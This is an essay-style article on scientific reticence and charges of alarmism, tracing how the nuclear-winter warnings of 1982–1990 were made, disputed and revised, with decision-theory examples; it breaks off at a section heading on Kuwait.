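# Scientific reticence and charges of alarmism in warnings about nuclear winter and climate change

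## Two ways a scientific warning can be wrong

Scientific reticence and alarmism are opposite faults in how scientists warn the public. Alarmism means claiming more danger, or more certainty, than the evidence supports. Scientific reticence is a reluctance to state a serious danger plainly before it has been proved; the term comes from James Hansen, a climate modeller at NASA. Since 1982, critics have accused two groups of scientists of one or the other. One group studies nuclear winter, the severe cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause after a nuclear war. The other studies the warming caused by carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases.

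In 1996 the economist Julian Simon wrote that Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, wanted his colleagues to consider stretching the truth. Schneider replied in the newsletter of the American Physical Society that he had not said this, and that Simon had taken his remark about a "double ethical bind" out of context. Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, complained that colleagues who voiced deep concern about the ice sheets in private would not do so in public. Climate scientists were thus accused of saying both too much and too little. Both charges can be true only of different claims, or of different parts of one warning, and much of the quarrelling comes from not saying which part is meant.

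### False alarms and missed warnings

A false alarm is a warning of harm that does not come, and a missed warning is harm that comes with no warning or one too weak to act on. Statisticians call these errors false positives and false negatives. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, explains why nobody can simply avoid both, using the example of laboratory animals dosed with dioxins, a family of toxic pollutants. Some animals get cancer even without a dose, so toxicologists have to decide how large an excess of cancers among the dosed animals counts as a real effect. If they set the threshold high, they rarely blame a harmless chemical but miss some harmful ones. If they lower it, they miss fewer harmful chemicals but blame more harmless ones. Using more animals or a better technique would reduce both errors.

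How much evidence to require depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, borrow two examples from Douglas. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one patient with a failing heart would be much worse. Criminal courts accept some mistaken acquittals to avoid mistaken convictions.

Weather forecasters have a formula for when to act on a warning, and Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's shepherd boy. Running up the hill costs the villagers an hour's work, worth C, whether or not there is a wolf. If a wolf comes and nobody runs, they lose sheep worth L. When the probability of a wolf is p, staying at home costs them pL on average, so they should run whenever p is greater than C/L. Roulston and Smith put C at $60 (six villagers for an hour at $10 each)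 and L at $600 (three sheep at $200 each), which gives a threshold of 10 per cent. The table below adds an invented second loss, a hundred times larger.

| Probability of a wolf | Cost of running | Average cost of staying home, $600 at stake | Average cost of staying home, $60,000 at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $60 | $0.60 | $60 |
| 1% | $60 | $6 | $600 |
| 10% | $60 | $60 | $6,000 |
| 50% | $60 | $300 | $30,000 |

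A warning can be worth giving even if it is very unlikely to come true. In the 1 per cent row, the villagers should stay at home if three sheep are at stake but run if $60,000 is at stake. Although 99 such warnings in 100 will turn out false, a hundred runs cost $6,000 and save $60,000 on average.

The argument assumes that running always saves the sheep, that somebody knows p, and that C is small. But the policies that people draw from warnings of nuclear winter or climate change, such as disarmament or a new energy system, take far more than an hour's work. If running cost $6,000, the threshold for the larger loss would go back up to 10 per cent. The formula also doesn't justify the boy shouting "fifty per cent" when he believes the probability is one per cent, because the case for acting on a small probability still holds when a warning states it accurately.

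People who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe look to nuclear winter and climate change because scientists in those cases also had to warn of a disaster nobody had yet seen, and were accused of exaggerating. When the journal *Nature* dismissed warnings of an AI catastrophe as "fearmongering" in 2023, Price and Connelly answered with the villagers' rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

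### What one non-event can show

In January 1992 a NASA research campaign found greatly elevated levels of chlorine monoxide, a compound that destroys ozone, in the Arctic stratosphere. In February the agency warned that an ozone hole like the Antarctic one could open there that spring. But the late winter was warmer than expected, so the cloud particles needed for the key reactions did not form, and no hole appeared.

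Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues describe the reaction in *Climate change prediction*. A *Washington Times* editorial accused NASA of crying wolf, and a scientist at NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, implied that the affair was "Chicken Little research". An unnamed NASA spokesman said that the agency would put out no further press release until it had a complete story. In the winter of 2010–11 Arctic ozone fell to its lowest recorded level, leaving a hole comparable to the Antarctic hole in some years.

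The quiet spring of 1992 is only weak evidence about whether NASA exaggerated. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 10 per cent, and a critic says the true figure is 1 per cent. A quiet spring then has a 90 per cent chance if the forecaster is right and a 99 per cent chance if the critic is. An onlooker who began evenly divided between them should favour the critic by about 52 to 48 after one quiet spring, and be about 95 per cent sure of the critic after thirty such warnings and thirty quiet springs. A long record can therefore expose an exaggerator, but a single non-event can't unless the forecaster claimed certainty. By the same reasoning, the ozone loss of 2011 shows that the danger was real but does not prove that NASA had the odds right in 1992.

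The warning about nuclear winter is conditional on a war that sets enough cities on fire to cool the Earth. Decades without a nuclear war neither support nor weaken that claim, so testing it requires examining the smoke and the physics. Climate projections, by contrast, can be compared with new measurements every year, which builds a record of their accuracy.

NASA's spokesman worried that people stop listening, which the simple rule leaves out. Roulston and Smith add this to their model by letting the share of people who respond rise as warnings become rarer and more certain. In the simplest version, where every forecast probability is equally common and acting costs very little, the best threshold for warning rises from nearly zero to about 58 per cent, close to the 60 per cent that Britain's severe-weather service used for its early warnings. So holding back can be rational and isn't necessarily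 cowardly.

But the model gives weaker support for staying silent about rare catastrophes. When high probabilities are rare and the audience is very intolerant of false alarms, raising the warning threshold cuts the average cost by less than 5 per cent, because such an audience hardly ever responds anyway. The model also depends on how false alarms affect response, which Roulston and Smith say is poorly understood.

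### Why caution is the working norm

Scientists cannot burn a hundred cities or double the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere as an experiment, so both warnings rely on climate models. Meereisportal's *Climate model*, a glossary entry on a German sea-ice website, defines a climate model as a numerical representation of the climate system based on the properties of its components, their interactions and their feedbacks. In practice it is a computer program. The modellers specify a quantity of smoke or greenhouse gas, and the program calculates temperature, wind and rain forward in time. The result depends on the input as much as on the physics, so even a sound model will predict an unrealistic winter if the modellers assume an implausible amount of smoke.

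A result then goes through peer review, in which other specialists look for mistakes and unsupported claims before a journal publishes the paper. According to Hansen's testimony *How Can We Avert Dangerous Climate Change?* (2007), two or three scientific peers had reviewed each of the journal papers he mainly relied on. This modest check probably catches overstatement more easily than understatement, because a reviewer can strike out a claim that goes too far but may never learn of one the author thought it wiser to leave out.

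In an assessment report, a group of experts reviews the published research on a question and states what is known and how confidently. The best-known body that produces such reports is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. In *How Trustworthy Are Scientific Assessments of Climate Change?*, a memo for the American Meteorological Society, Higgins lists what makes these reports credible. Among other things, the authors should consider all the evidence, for and against, open their drafts to outside reviewers and deal with every comment on its scientific merit. He defends the main climate assessments as accurate but thinks they underestimate the risk, partly because their authors prefer to err on the side of caution and want everyone to agree.

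The IPCC attaches graded terms of confidence and likelihood to its findings so that readers can tell firm results from tentative ones. In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (2019), Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues counted these terms in the physical-science part of the panel's fifth report and judged its tone "remarkably conservative".

The best defence of scientific reticence came in reply to Hansen. In *When it's right to be reticent*, Ball (2007) argues that science advances through self-doubt, and that it loses its credibility, and stops being science, when it claims a certainty it doesn't have. Ball accepts that scientists may voice hunches as individuals, but thinks they should keep their caveats when they speak for science. Hansen grants that caution has its merits and that the IPCC probably needs it, since the panel must keep the agreement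 of most of the world's governments and can't go beyond the evidence.

Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists ask for more evidence before accepting an alarming conclusion than before accepting a dull one, because they expect one another to show restraint. If so, the habit that prevents false alarms also produces missed warnings, even when no one intends to play a danger down. Brysse and colleagues call this erring on the side of least drama. Testing this hypothesis requires comparing past projections with what then happened. Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, sensibly conclude that scientists should aim to be accurate rather than conservative or adventurous, and should then get the accurate statement across, but under real uncertainty someone still has to choose what to say first.

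### The four parts of a warning

Schneider urged scientists to tell their audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific matters, while "what to do" is a choice about values. A warning can be split further into the estimate, the stated confidence, the case chosen for emphasis and the policy conclusion, each of which can be too strong or too weak.

Suppose engineers are studying an old dam above a town. Two computer models and a survey of the valley all give a depth of about three metres of water in the main street after a collapse, and the engineers think this is probably right. But if the dam collapsed, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the reservoir would be full, and then the water would reach six metres.

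| Part of the warning | What the evidence supports | Overstated | Understated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | About three metres of water | "Five metres" | "One metre" |
| Stated confidence | Probably right | "We are certain" | "Nobody can say anything useful about the depth" |
| Case chosen for emphasis | Three metres, with a one-in-twenty chance of six | The press release describes only the six-metre flood and leaves out its odds | The press release never mentions six metres |
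| Policy conclusion | The depth matters to a decision about repairs, and so do the price and what the residents value | "The figures prove that the town must move" | "The figures give the town no reason to act" |

The third row causes the most trouble, because a press release can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Six metres is possible, and a critic who checks the number will find it in the engineers' report, but a resident who reads only the press release will still be misled.

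Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes should be allowed to influence the first two rows. Douglas, building on earlier work by Richard Rudner and Carl Hempel, holds that they must. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one risks being wrong. If the error would hurt people, Douglas argues, the scientist should weigh that harm in deciding how much evidence is enough. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) reject this. They argue in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* that letting social values set the standard of proof invites wishful thinking and weakens the conclusion, and that judging whether the evidence suffices is separate from deciding what to do.

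The separation mostly works for public warnings. An engineer can leave the figure of three metres and the word "probably" unchanged, and use the stakes to decide how urgently to call the mayor. But Douglas points out that scientists also make risky choices earlier, about methods and doubtful data, that the mayor doesn't see.

A real warning can also give a good estimate but express confidence in it too early. Ball thinks Hansen was almost certainly right when he said in the late 1980s that human-made warming had already begun, but that Hansen's colleagues were also right to hold back because the science could not yet support the claim.

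The IPCC's 2007 report had faults in both directions. It overstated how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting because of a plain mistake in an estimate. Its projections of sea-level rise were low because the IPCC left out changes in the great ice sheets that it did not know how to calculate, a caveat it stated in the report. Only about 30 per cent of media reports mentioned that caveat, according to *Errors in Climate Science May Hide Real Risks* (2014), a summary by the research institute CIRES of a study led by William Anderegg.

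## Nuclear winter is announced, 1982–1984

Before 1982, official studies of how a nuclear war would damage the atmosphere dealt mainly with dust and the ozone layer. *Reassessing the “Nuclear Winter” Theory* (Ichimasa 2022) recounts that a 1975 report by the US National Research Council compared the dust from a large war with that from the Krakatoa eruption of 1883, which may have cooled the Earth by a few tenths of a degree. Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist working in Germany, reviewed the report after sampling forest smoke in Brazil. According to a history published by the American Institute of Physics, he worried that the report had concentrated on dust and had not fully counted the smoke from burning cities and forests.

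Crutzen and John Birks, of the University of Colorado, published their own estimate in the Swedish journal *Ambio* in 1982, in "The atmosphere after a nuclear war: Twilight at noon". Crutzen and Brauch reprint it in *Paul J. Crutzen* (2016). Crutzen and Birks assumed a war of 5,750 megatons (a megaton is the explosive energy of a million tonnes of TNT) that would burn a million square kilometres of forest, about the area of Denmark, Norway and Sweden together.

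Crutzen and Birks estimated the smoke from forest fires in two ways. If a quarter of the plant matter burned and each tonne gave off 75 kilograms of particles, the fires would produce about 400 million tonnes of smoke. They got about 200 million tonnes by scaling up from ordinary American wildfires, which burned about 18,000 square kilometres a year and released 3.5 million tonnes of particles. Burning cities, oil and gas would add more. They concluded that noon sunlight at the ground would fall by at least half, and possibly to less than a hundredth of normal. The gloom would last for many weeks and make farming in the Northern Hemisphere virtually impossible if the war came in the growing season.

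Smoke had already had this effect on a smaller scale in September 1950, when more than a hundred forest fires in western Canada halved the sunlight over Washington. The weak point in Crutzen and Birks's argument was the area of forest that would burn, which nobody really knew. They thought a million square kilometres was too low, but the official estimate they cited for a smaller attack on the United States alone ranged from 400,000 to 6 million.

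### How the TTAPS authors calculated a winter

Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University and a famous populariser of science, came to the question of nuclear winter through studying Mars. When the spacecraft Mariner 9 reached the planet in late 1971, a dust storm covered it. The dust absorbed sunlight, which warmed the air and left the ground unusually cold. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, describes how he, James Pollack and Brian Toon then calculated the cooling after volcanic eruptions on Earth and got answers that agreed well with measurements. Richard Turco, a specialist in the effects of nuclear weapons, and Thomas Ackerman joined them, and the initials of the five surnames gave their paper its nickname, TTAPS. The volcanoes were a useful but limited test of the method, since they cool the Earth by a fraction of a degree and the group was about to predict a fall of tens of degrees.

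The group ran several dozen scenarios. The baseline was a 5,000-megaton war with 10,400 explosions, in which a fifth of the explosive power fell on urban or industrial targets.

In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan gives the baseline assumptions about cities. Fires burn 12,000 square kilometres of inner city, consuming 10 grams of material per square centimetre, of which 1.1 per cent rises as smoke. They also burn 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs, consuming 1.5 grams per square centimetre, of which 3.6 per cent rises as smoke. These figures imply about 13 million tonnes of smoke from inner cities and 124 million from suburbs. Ichimasa puts the baseline total at 225 million tonnes of smoke and 65 million of dust, so about 90 million tonnes of smoke must have come from other fires, presumably mostly in forests and grassland.

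Rain soon washes smoke out of the troposphere, the lower layer of the atmosphere where weather happens, but particles that reach the stratosphere above it take about a year to come down. The group assumed that only about 5 per cent of the smoke would get that high, which is one reason the winter in its baseline case lasts months rather than years.

**The sunlight.** Optical depth measures how strongly a layer of smoke blocks light: at depth *t*, a fraction e^(−t) of direct light gets through. Suppose that 150 million tonnes of smoke (1.5 × 10^14 grams) spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, whose area is 2.55 × 10^14 square metres. Each square metre then has 0.59 grams of smoke above it. If each gram absorbs as much light as a black sheet of 5 square metres, an illustrative value, the optical depth is 0.59 × 5, or about 2.9. About 5 per cent of the light from an overhead sun gets through.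 The same sum for other amounts of smoke gives:

| Smoke over the hemisphere | Optical depth | Direct overhead sunlight that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million tonnes | 1.0 | 38% |
| 100 million tonnes | 2.0 | 14% |
| 150 million tonnes | 2.9 | 5% |
| 225 million tonnes | 4.4 | 1% |
| 300 million tonnes | 5.9 | 0.3% |

Each extra 50 million tonnes of smoke removes more than 60 per cent of the remaining light. An error of a factor of two in the amount of smoke therefore makes a very large difference, and that amount was the least certain number in the calculation. Outside estimates did not settle it. Crutzen, Galbally and Bruhl (1984), in *Atmospheric Effects From Post-Nuclear Fires*, put the black smoke from a large war at more than 100 million tonnes. That is enough to matter, but the true figure could be much higher.

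When smoke blocks the sun, land loses heat faster than it gains it, while the smoky air above warms. In the baseline case, light at the ground fell to a few per cent of normal. Land temperatures fell to −25 °C, except near coasts, and stayed below freezing for months. The oceans hold so much heat that they cooled by a few degrees at most.

The group also modelled an attack of only 100 megatons, less than 1 per cent of the world's arsenals, all of it on the centres of a hundred cities. Sagan thought this case was the most surprising part of the work.

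| | 5,000-megaton baseline | 100-megaton attack on cities |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions | 10,400, of 0.1 to 10 megatons each | 1,000, of 0.1 megatons each |
| Share of explosive power on urban or industrial targets | 20% | 100% |
| Share of burned inner-city material that rises as smoke | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Average daylight in the Northern Hemisphere | A few per cent of normal | A few per cent of normal |
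| Cold on land | −25 °C, below freezing for months | "Almost as severe", in Sagan's words |
| Recovery | Still incomplete after 300 days | Within a degree of normal before 300 days |

As the third row shows, the group assumed that the share of burned material turning into smoke would be three times as large in the small war as in the inner cities of the baseline. With the baseline's 1.1 per cent, the same hundred cities would have produced a third of the smoke, and the table of optical depths shows how much more light would then have reached the ground. Inner cities might well burn as the group assumed if firestorms carried their smoke upwards. But the claim that a small war could cause a nuclear winter depended on this assumption much more than the claim about a large war did.

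### What the model left out

The abstract of *Nuclear winter*, the TTAPS paper, calls the results "necessarily imprecise". The model was one-dimensional, following a single column of air from the ground upwards with no sideways movement. In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and colleagues described the 1983 figures as first-order estimates that assumed annual-average sunlight and treated land and ocean separately.

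Each of these simplifications changes the answer. Winds off the sea warm a real continent, but a model that keeps land and ocean apart leaves out that warmth. A model that uses average sunlight has no summer or winter, although the season of a war matters a great deal to crops. Spreading the smoke evenly darkens the whole hemisphere. If the 150 million tonnes in the worked example covered only half the hemisphere, the ground underneath would get 0.3 per cent of direct sunlight and the other half would get all of it, so the average would be about 50 per cent instead of 5.

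Sagan told readers of the policy journal *Foreign Affairs* about some of this. Preliminary estimates, he wrote, suggested that winds would moderate the cooling in the Northern Hemisphere by some 30 per cent, so that a drop of 40 °C, for example, would become one of 30 °C. He left this correction out of the rest of the article "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out two effects that would have made things worse. Smoke high in the troposphere might meet little rain, and the warmed upper air might stop particles from mixing downwards. His omissions were therefore more even-handed than the wind correction alone suggests, but the number his readers took away was still colder than his own best guess about the wind implied.

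Later three-dimensional models brought the estimates of cooling down, and the next few years' quarrel was largely about how far.

### From a closed meeting to the front pages

The group had planned to present its results at a meeting of the American Geophysical Union in 1982. According to Ichimasa, senior people at NASA's Ames Research Center, where Toon and Pollack worked, forced them to withdraw the paper. The group then arranged its own review, and on 22–26 April 1983 almost a hundred scientists met privately in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to examine the findings in detail. Forty biologists considered how the predicted climate would affect living things.

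The public heard about it that autumn. Sagan wrote an article for *Parade*, a magazine that came with American Sunday newspapers, and a conference followed in Washington on 31 October and 1 November, with a satellite link to scientists in the Soviet Union. The conference opened on Halloween, and Fellman, in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, quotes Sagan as deeply wishing that what he had to say "were only a ghost story".

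The organisers were also lucky in their timing. US troops had just invaded Grenada, and Porter, one of the people promoting the story, thought the invasion had helped the conference get coverage rather than crowding it out of the news. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), he reckoned that reporters returning from the island, where restrictions on coverage had left them short of news, had to write about something else.

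*Science* published the TTAPS paper on 23 December 1983, nearly eight weeks after the conference, along with a companion paper on the biological consequences by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, Sagan and 18 others. Until then, the public had the conclusions, but scientists who had not been at Cambridge had no published paper to check them against. Sagan's article in *Foreign Affairs*, which he wrote while both papers were in press, appeared the same winter. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) describes a "fierce debate" that began with the TTAPS paper and lasted for the rest of the decade.

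Sagan was easy to criticize for going to the press before the journal. Doing so does not show that anything he said was false, and the closed review was more thorough than the checks most papers get before publication. But it deprived unsympathetic experts of the chance to object before the headlines appeared.

### The paper and the magazines

The *Science* abstract and Sagan's two articles describe the same calculations. They differ in tone, and in a few places they differ in substance.

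| | Abstract in *Science* | *Parade* | *Foreign Affairs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Results "necessarily imprecise", but the most probable effects serious | Arguments remain on "points of detail"; the overall conclusion "seems to be agreed upon" | No "assured prognostications", but "general agreement on the overall conclusions" |
| Cold on land | Can reach −15 to −25 °C | −25 °C in the baseline, "even for a summer war" | A drop of about 40 °C, or 30 °C after allowing for winds |
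| Human survival | A possible "serious threat to human survivors" | "A real possibility of the extinction of the human species" | "A real danger of the extinction of humanity" |

The abstract ends with the wording about a threat to survivors, which assumes that some people would survive. *Nuclear Winter*, a Russian reprint (Turko, Toon and colleagues, 1991), includes the same abstract.

*Parade* gave a temperature from the cold end of the range and applied it to all land except "narrow strips of coastline". Looking back in 1990, Turco and his co-authors gave average land coolings of 10 to 25 °C and limited the larger figure, 30 to 35 °C, to the deep interiors of continents. The model used annual-average sunlight, so it had not specifically simulated a summer war.

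The extinction claim came from the biologists. Ehrlich and his colleagues wrote that most tropical plants and animals could be expected to die out, that eventually there might be no human survivors in the Northern Hemisphere, and that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* "cannot be excluded". That last statement is weak, since it would be true at odds of one in a million. "A real possibility" sounds stronger and "a real danger" stronger still, but none of the three phrases gives a probability. The biologists were also reasoning about combinations of cold, darkness, radiation and poisonous smoke that, as Sagan admitted, nobody had tested on living things, even in an aquarium.

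Sagan told *Parade*'s readers that the group might have left out something important and that the effects might be more modest, but he immediately added that further bad effects were likely. Of the four parts of a warning, *Parade* was weakest in its choice of which case to emphasize. Most of what Sagan wrote about the estimate is in the papers, but readers could not tell that extinction was a much shakier claim than a few months of frost.

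For comparison, Physics Today's *atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter* (1984) reported the work to physicists that February as a "gloomy possibility" and said the smoke might cool large regions. A sober account for outsiders was possible, though it would have reached far fewer people.

### Why Sagan went public

Sagan opened his *Foreign Affairs* article by arguing that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence than do assertions on other matters where the stakes" are lower. Critics could have used this principle against him, but he believed that the nuclear winter work met the standard. It had been through the review in Cambridge, other groups had made half a dozen confirming calculations, and a crude three-dimensional Soviet model showed temperature drops of 15 to more than 40 °C over much of the globe forty days after a war. These were real checks, but a second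 climate model supplied with similar amounts of smoke can confirm only the physics, not whether cities would produce that smoke.

Sagan had a second, opposing principle. "In an uncertain matter of such gravity, it is wise to contemplate the worst", he wrote, especially when the worst is not extremely unlikely. In *Parade* he asked whether, with billions of lives at stake, the conservative scientist assumes that things will turn out better or worse than calculated. He cited past surprises. In 1954 the Bravo test on Bikini Atoll exploded with about twice the expected force, the wind shifted, and fallout came down on people more than 200 kilometres away. Scientists had also been slow to see what nuclear explosions could do to satellites and the ozone layer.

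The two principles are compatible if one is about what to believe and the other about what to prepare for, which is how the villagers' rule treats a small chance of a wolf. But Sagan's record of surprises is relevant only to effects nobody has thought of yet. It is no reason to leave out a known effect, such as the moderating winds.

Sagan's other reasons for speaking out were political. Every American and Soviet leader since 1945, he wrote, had made decisions about nuclear war without knowing about this danger. Publicizing it could also make war less likely. If smoke from a first strike would drift back and freeze the attacker's country within days, the strike would be suicidal even without retaliation, but that could deter only a leader who knew about it. Uninvolved countries, such as India or Brazil, had a right to know that they could collapse without being bombed, and they might press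 the nuclear powers to change course. Sagan also calculated that if the world's population held steady for ten million years, some 500 trillion people were yet to be born, so extinction would be about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions.

From this he estimated that a war could set off the climatic catastrophe at a level of very roughly 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000. He therefore called for cuts of more than 90 per cent, which he described as an "apparently inescapable conclusion" of the new findings.

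Sagan considered several ways to prevent or survive a nuclear winter, and argued against each of them. A treaty not to target cities would be impossible to verify, because either side could retarget its missiles within the hour. Small, accurate warheads that burrow before exploding would start fewer fires, but they would also make a first strike more tempting. Shelters would do nothing for countries that couldn't afford them, and a missile defence that let through 5 to 30 per cent of an attack could still allow enough explosions to cause a nuclear winter. These are serious arguments about strategy, and a reader could accept every temperature estimate in the TTAPS paper and still disagree with them.

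The threshold was less certain than it looked in a policy journal. In the model, smoke cools the Earth, and Sagan's footnote puts the critical amount at about 100 million tonnes. The number of warheads needed to produce that much smoke depends on what they hit. At the fuel load and smoke fraction he assumed for the 100-megaton case, each of its thousand explosions would have to burn about 30 square kilometres of inner city. Two thousand warheads on missile silos in open farmland would burn much less. Sagan acknowledged that the threshold depended on targeting and called it very rough. He then argued that because it was uncertain, a prudent government should assume a value below the bottom of the range.

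## The charges of exaggeration against the nuclear-winter authors, 1984–1991

Six weeks after *Science* published the TTAPS paper, the physicist S. Fred Singer attacked it in the *Wall Street Journal*. Singer wrote that Sagan's scenario might well be correct, but that it relied on so many assumptions and left out so much that the prediction "isn't particularly useful". The TTAPS authors replied in the same newspaper, and the dispute spread to *Nature*, *Science* and *Foreign Affairs*. *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict* (Muench, Banta et al., 1988), a review for the US Air Force, found that most scientists either accepted the idea or waited for better calculations. Those who published objections included Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, and John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*.

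Critics often combined complaints that can be judged separately. Some thought the predicted cooling was too large. Others objected to the certainty of the claims, the choice of cases or the call for disarmament, and the angriest accused the scientists of running a political campaign.

### Was the cooling too large?

Singer doubted that the ground would cool at all. He argued that smoke and dust also trap heat leaving the surface, and that smouldering ruins would add more. He calculated that land burning an ounce of fuel per square foot each day would give off 50 watts per square metre, several times the 8 watts of sunlight that reached the ground in the darkest days of the TTAPS model. Starley Thompson, Stephen Schneider and Curt Covey, climate modellers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, replied that this figure applied only where something was burning. Averaged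 over all the land between 30 and 70 degrees north, the fires would supply about 1 watt per square metre, against 200 to 300 watts of lost sunlight.

That answered Singer's point about the smouldering ruins, but his point about trapped heat was stronger. Thompson's group and the TTAPS authors both told him that the effect was too small to matter much. When Thompson's group later added it to their model, the simulated surface was about 6 °C warmer. Singer was right that the modellers had left out something large, though he was wrong to doubt that the ground would cool.

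Teller's main objection was that rain would probably keep smoke from staying in the lower atmosphere for months. The atmosphere holds thousands of times more water than the 225 million tonnes of smoke in the TTAPS baseline, and it recycles that water in about a week. Muench and colleagues simulated clouds over a burning city five times, and in most runs rain immediately removed less than 5 per cent of the smoke. But in a British Meteorological Office model, a patch of smoke 150 kilometres across heated up in the June sun and created its own clouds within hours. Rain from such clouds might wash out much of the smoke over the first few days. Neither model settled the matter, since the British one did not represent how smoke and water droplets affect each other.

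Critics also compared nuclear war with a volcanic eruption. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 put about 200 million tonnes of particles into the stratosphere, and the Northern Hemisphere cooled by only 0.4 to 0.7 °C. The comparison fails because volcanic particles mostly scatter sunlight, much of which still reaches the ground, whereas soot absorbs it.

The critics' strongest argument concerned the quantity of smoke. Cresson Kearny, a civil-defence researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued that rubble would bury much of a city's fuel and that the TTAPS figure for wildfires was ten times too high. The authors replied that rubble had burned in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They also recalculated the wildfires with half the burned area and found only slightly less smoke, because the fires would consume more fuel per square kilometre. By February 1986, however, researchers at a conference at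 NASA's Ames laboratory were presenting estimates of city fuel as low as a third of earlier ones. They also reported that soot particles stick together as they drift, which could cut the optical depth by up to another factor of three.

Muench and colleagues then worked out a low and a high case for Air Force planners. The table compares the smoke in each case with the TTAPS baseline, using the even spread over the Northern Hemisphere and the illustrative absorption from the earlier worked example.

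| | Smoke | Light absorbed by each gram, as area of black sheet | Optical depth | Direct overhead sunlight that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTAPS baseline, 1983 | 225 million tonnes | 5 square metres | 4.4 | 1% |
| Air Force high case, 1988 | 110 million tonnes | 2.5 square metres | 1.1 | 34% |
| Air Force low case, 1988 | 30 million tonnes | 3 square metres | 0.35 | 70% |

Muench and colleagues thought many investigators would find even their high case larger than a best guess. A sky that lets through a third of the sunlight would still be very bad for crops, but it would be much brighter than the near-darkness predicted in 1983.

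### What three-dimensional models changed

A three-dimensional climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes, in this case about 500 kilometres wide, and lets air, heat and smoke move between them, so it can include the sea winds and seasons that the TTAPS model left out. Covey, Schneider and Thompson published a first version in *Nature* in March 1984. Teller read its cooling as two to ten times smaller than that of TTAPS, depending on the season. The model still kept all the smoke in the air throughout its 20-day run.

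The group then added rain, the clumping of particles, the heat that smoke traps, and dust. *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) presented the results in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had called for deep cuts in arsenals. Thompson and Schneider found much less cooling than earlier studies had for the same amount of smoke, and they judged the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the original hypothesis extremely improbable. Schneider had told the Ames conference that after a severe 6,500-megaton war, July temperatures in the middle of the United States might be a little above 10 °C (50 °F), perhaps 15 °C below normal. In the TTAPS baseline, land temperatures fell to about −23 °C after three weeks.

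The journal's next issue carried the replies. Sagan objected that Thompson and Schneider had reproduced the TTAPS temperature curve without the correction for ocean warmth given in the text of the 1983 paper. He also thought they had put the smoke too low in the atmosphere and removed it too soon. Thompson and Schneider answered that the gap would remain large even with the ocean correction. This was a fair answer about the curve, but the height of the smoke remained uncertain.

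Richard Turco, the lead author of the TTAPS paper, did not dispute the new numbers but pointed out that a summer cooling of only 5 to 10 °C would severely damage agriculture. George Rathjens and Ronald Siegel of MIT, however, suggested that even "nuclear fall" might be too strong a name, and that the subject distracted people from the other effects of nuclear war.

Thompson and Schneider rejected this support. They wrote that a cooling of 3.5 °C between 10 and 30 degrees north might sound mild, but that their model could be wrong and a failure of the monsoon rains could cause mass starvation. They also worried about early autumn frosts, and were willing to keep the name "nuclear winter" for the combination of dim light, fallout and polluted air. They now thought hunger a more likely cause of death than cold, but nothing they wrote supports the belief that they had shown the danger to be imaginary.

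### Two committees and a retreat

Two large committees had reviewed the evidence shortly before this. The National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985) was the work of 18 scientists whom the Pentagon had asked for advice. They considered a 6,500-megaton war whose targets included the largest cities of both alliances, and calculated that smoke could block 99 per cent of sunlight within days. They concluded that severe climatic effects were clearly possible, but that the uncertainties were enormous.

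The other report came from the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), an international body that drew on some 350 scientists. It left out policy, offered no single baseline and examined the effects on food. According to Muench and colleagues, it found that a couple of summer months only 2 to 4 °C cooler than usual, together with less sunlight, less rain and broken transport, could starve perhaps a billion people. More people might die in countries outside the war than in those fighting it. This finding largely holds even though estimates of the cooling have shrunk, because it never depended on extreme cold.

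In January 1990 the TTAPS authors revised their estimates in *Science*. They now expected a full-scale midsummer war to cool the northern mid-latitudes by 10 to 20 °C on average, compared with 15 to 25 °C in their first paper. The *New York Times* reported this under the headline "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back". Turco told the newspaper that "the basic physics we proposed turned out to be correct", though the size of the effects had moderated somewhat. Schneider said the numbers had more or less converged with his own, and that he would still call the result nuclear fall.

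Rathjens used lower figures for smoke and got about 9 °C. The amount of fuel also remained in dispute. The TTAPS authors assumed that a war would burn 5,075 million tonnes of material. Richard Small, a fire specialist at a Los Angeles research company, estimated that at most 1,475 million tonnes could burn in the United States, and thought Europe and the Soviet Union had less. Even if all three regions had as much fuel as the United States, the total would be only 4,425 million tonnes. His American figure also assumed that every Soviet weapon worked and everything flammable caught fire.

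The first estimate was too high, though the two TTAPS ranges overlap between 15 and 20 °C. Most of the correction came from including physics that TTAPS had acknowledged leaving out of the 1983 paper. Michael MacCracken, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told a conference in August 1983 that smoke might cool the middle of continents by a few tens of degrees, so scientists who wanted disarmament were not the only ones with high estimates.

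### Certainty, and the test in Kuwait

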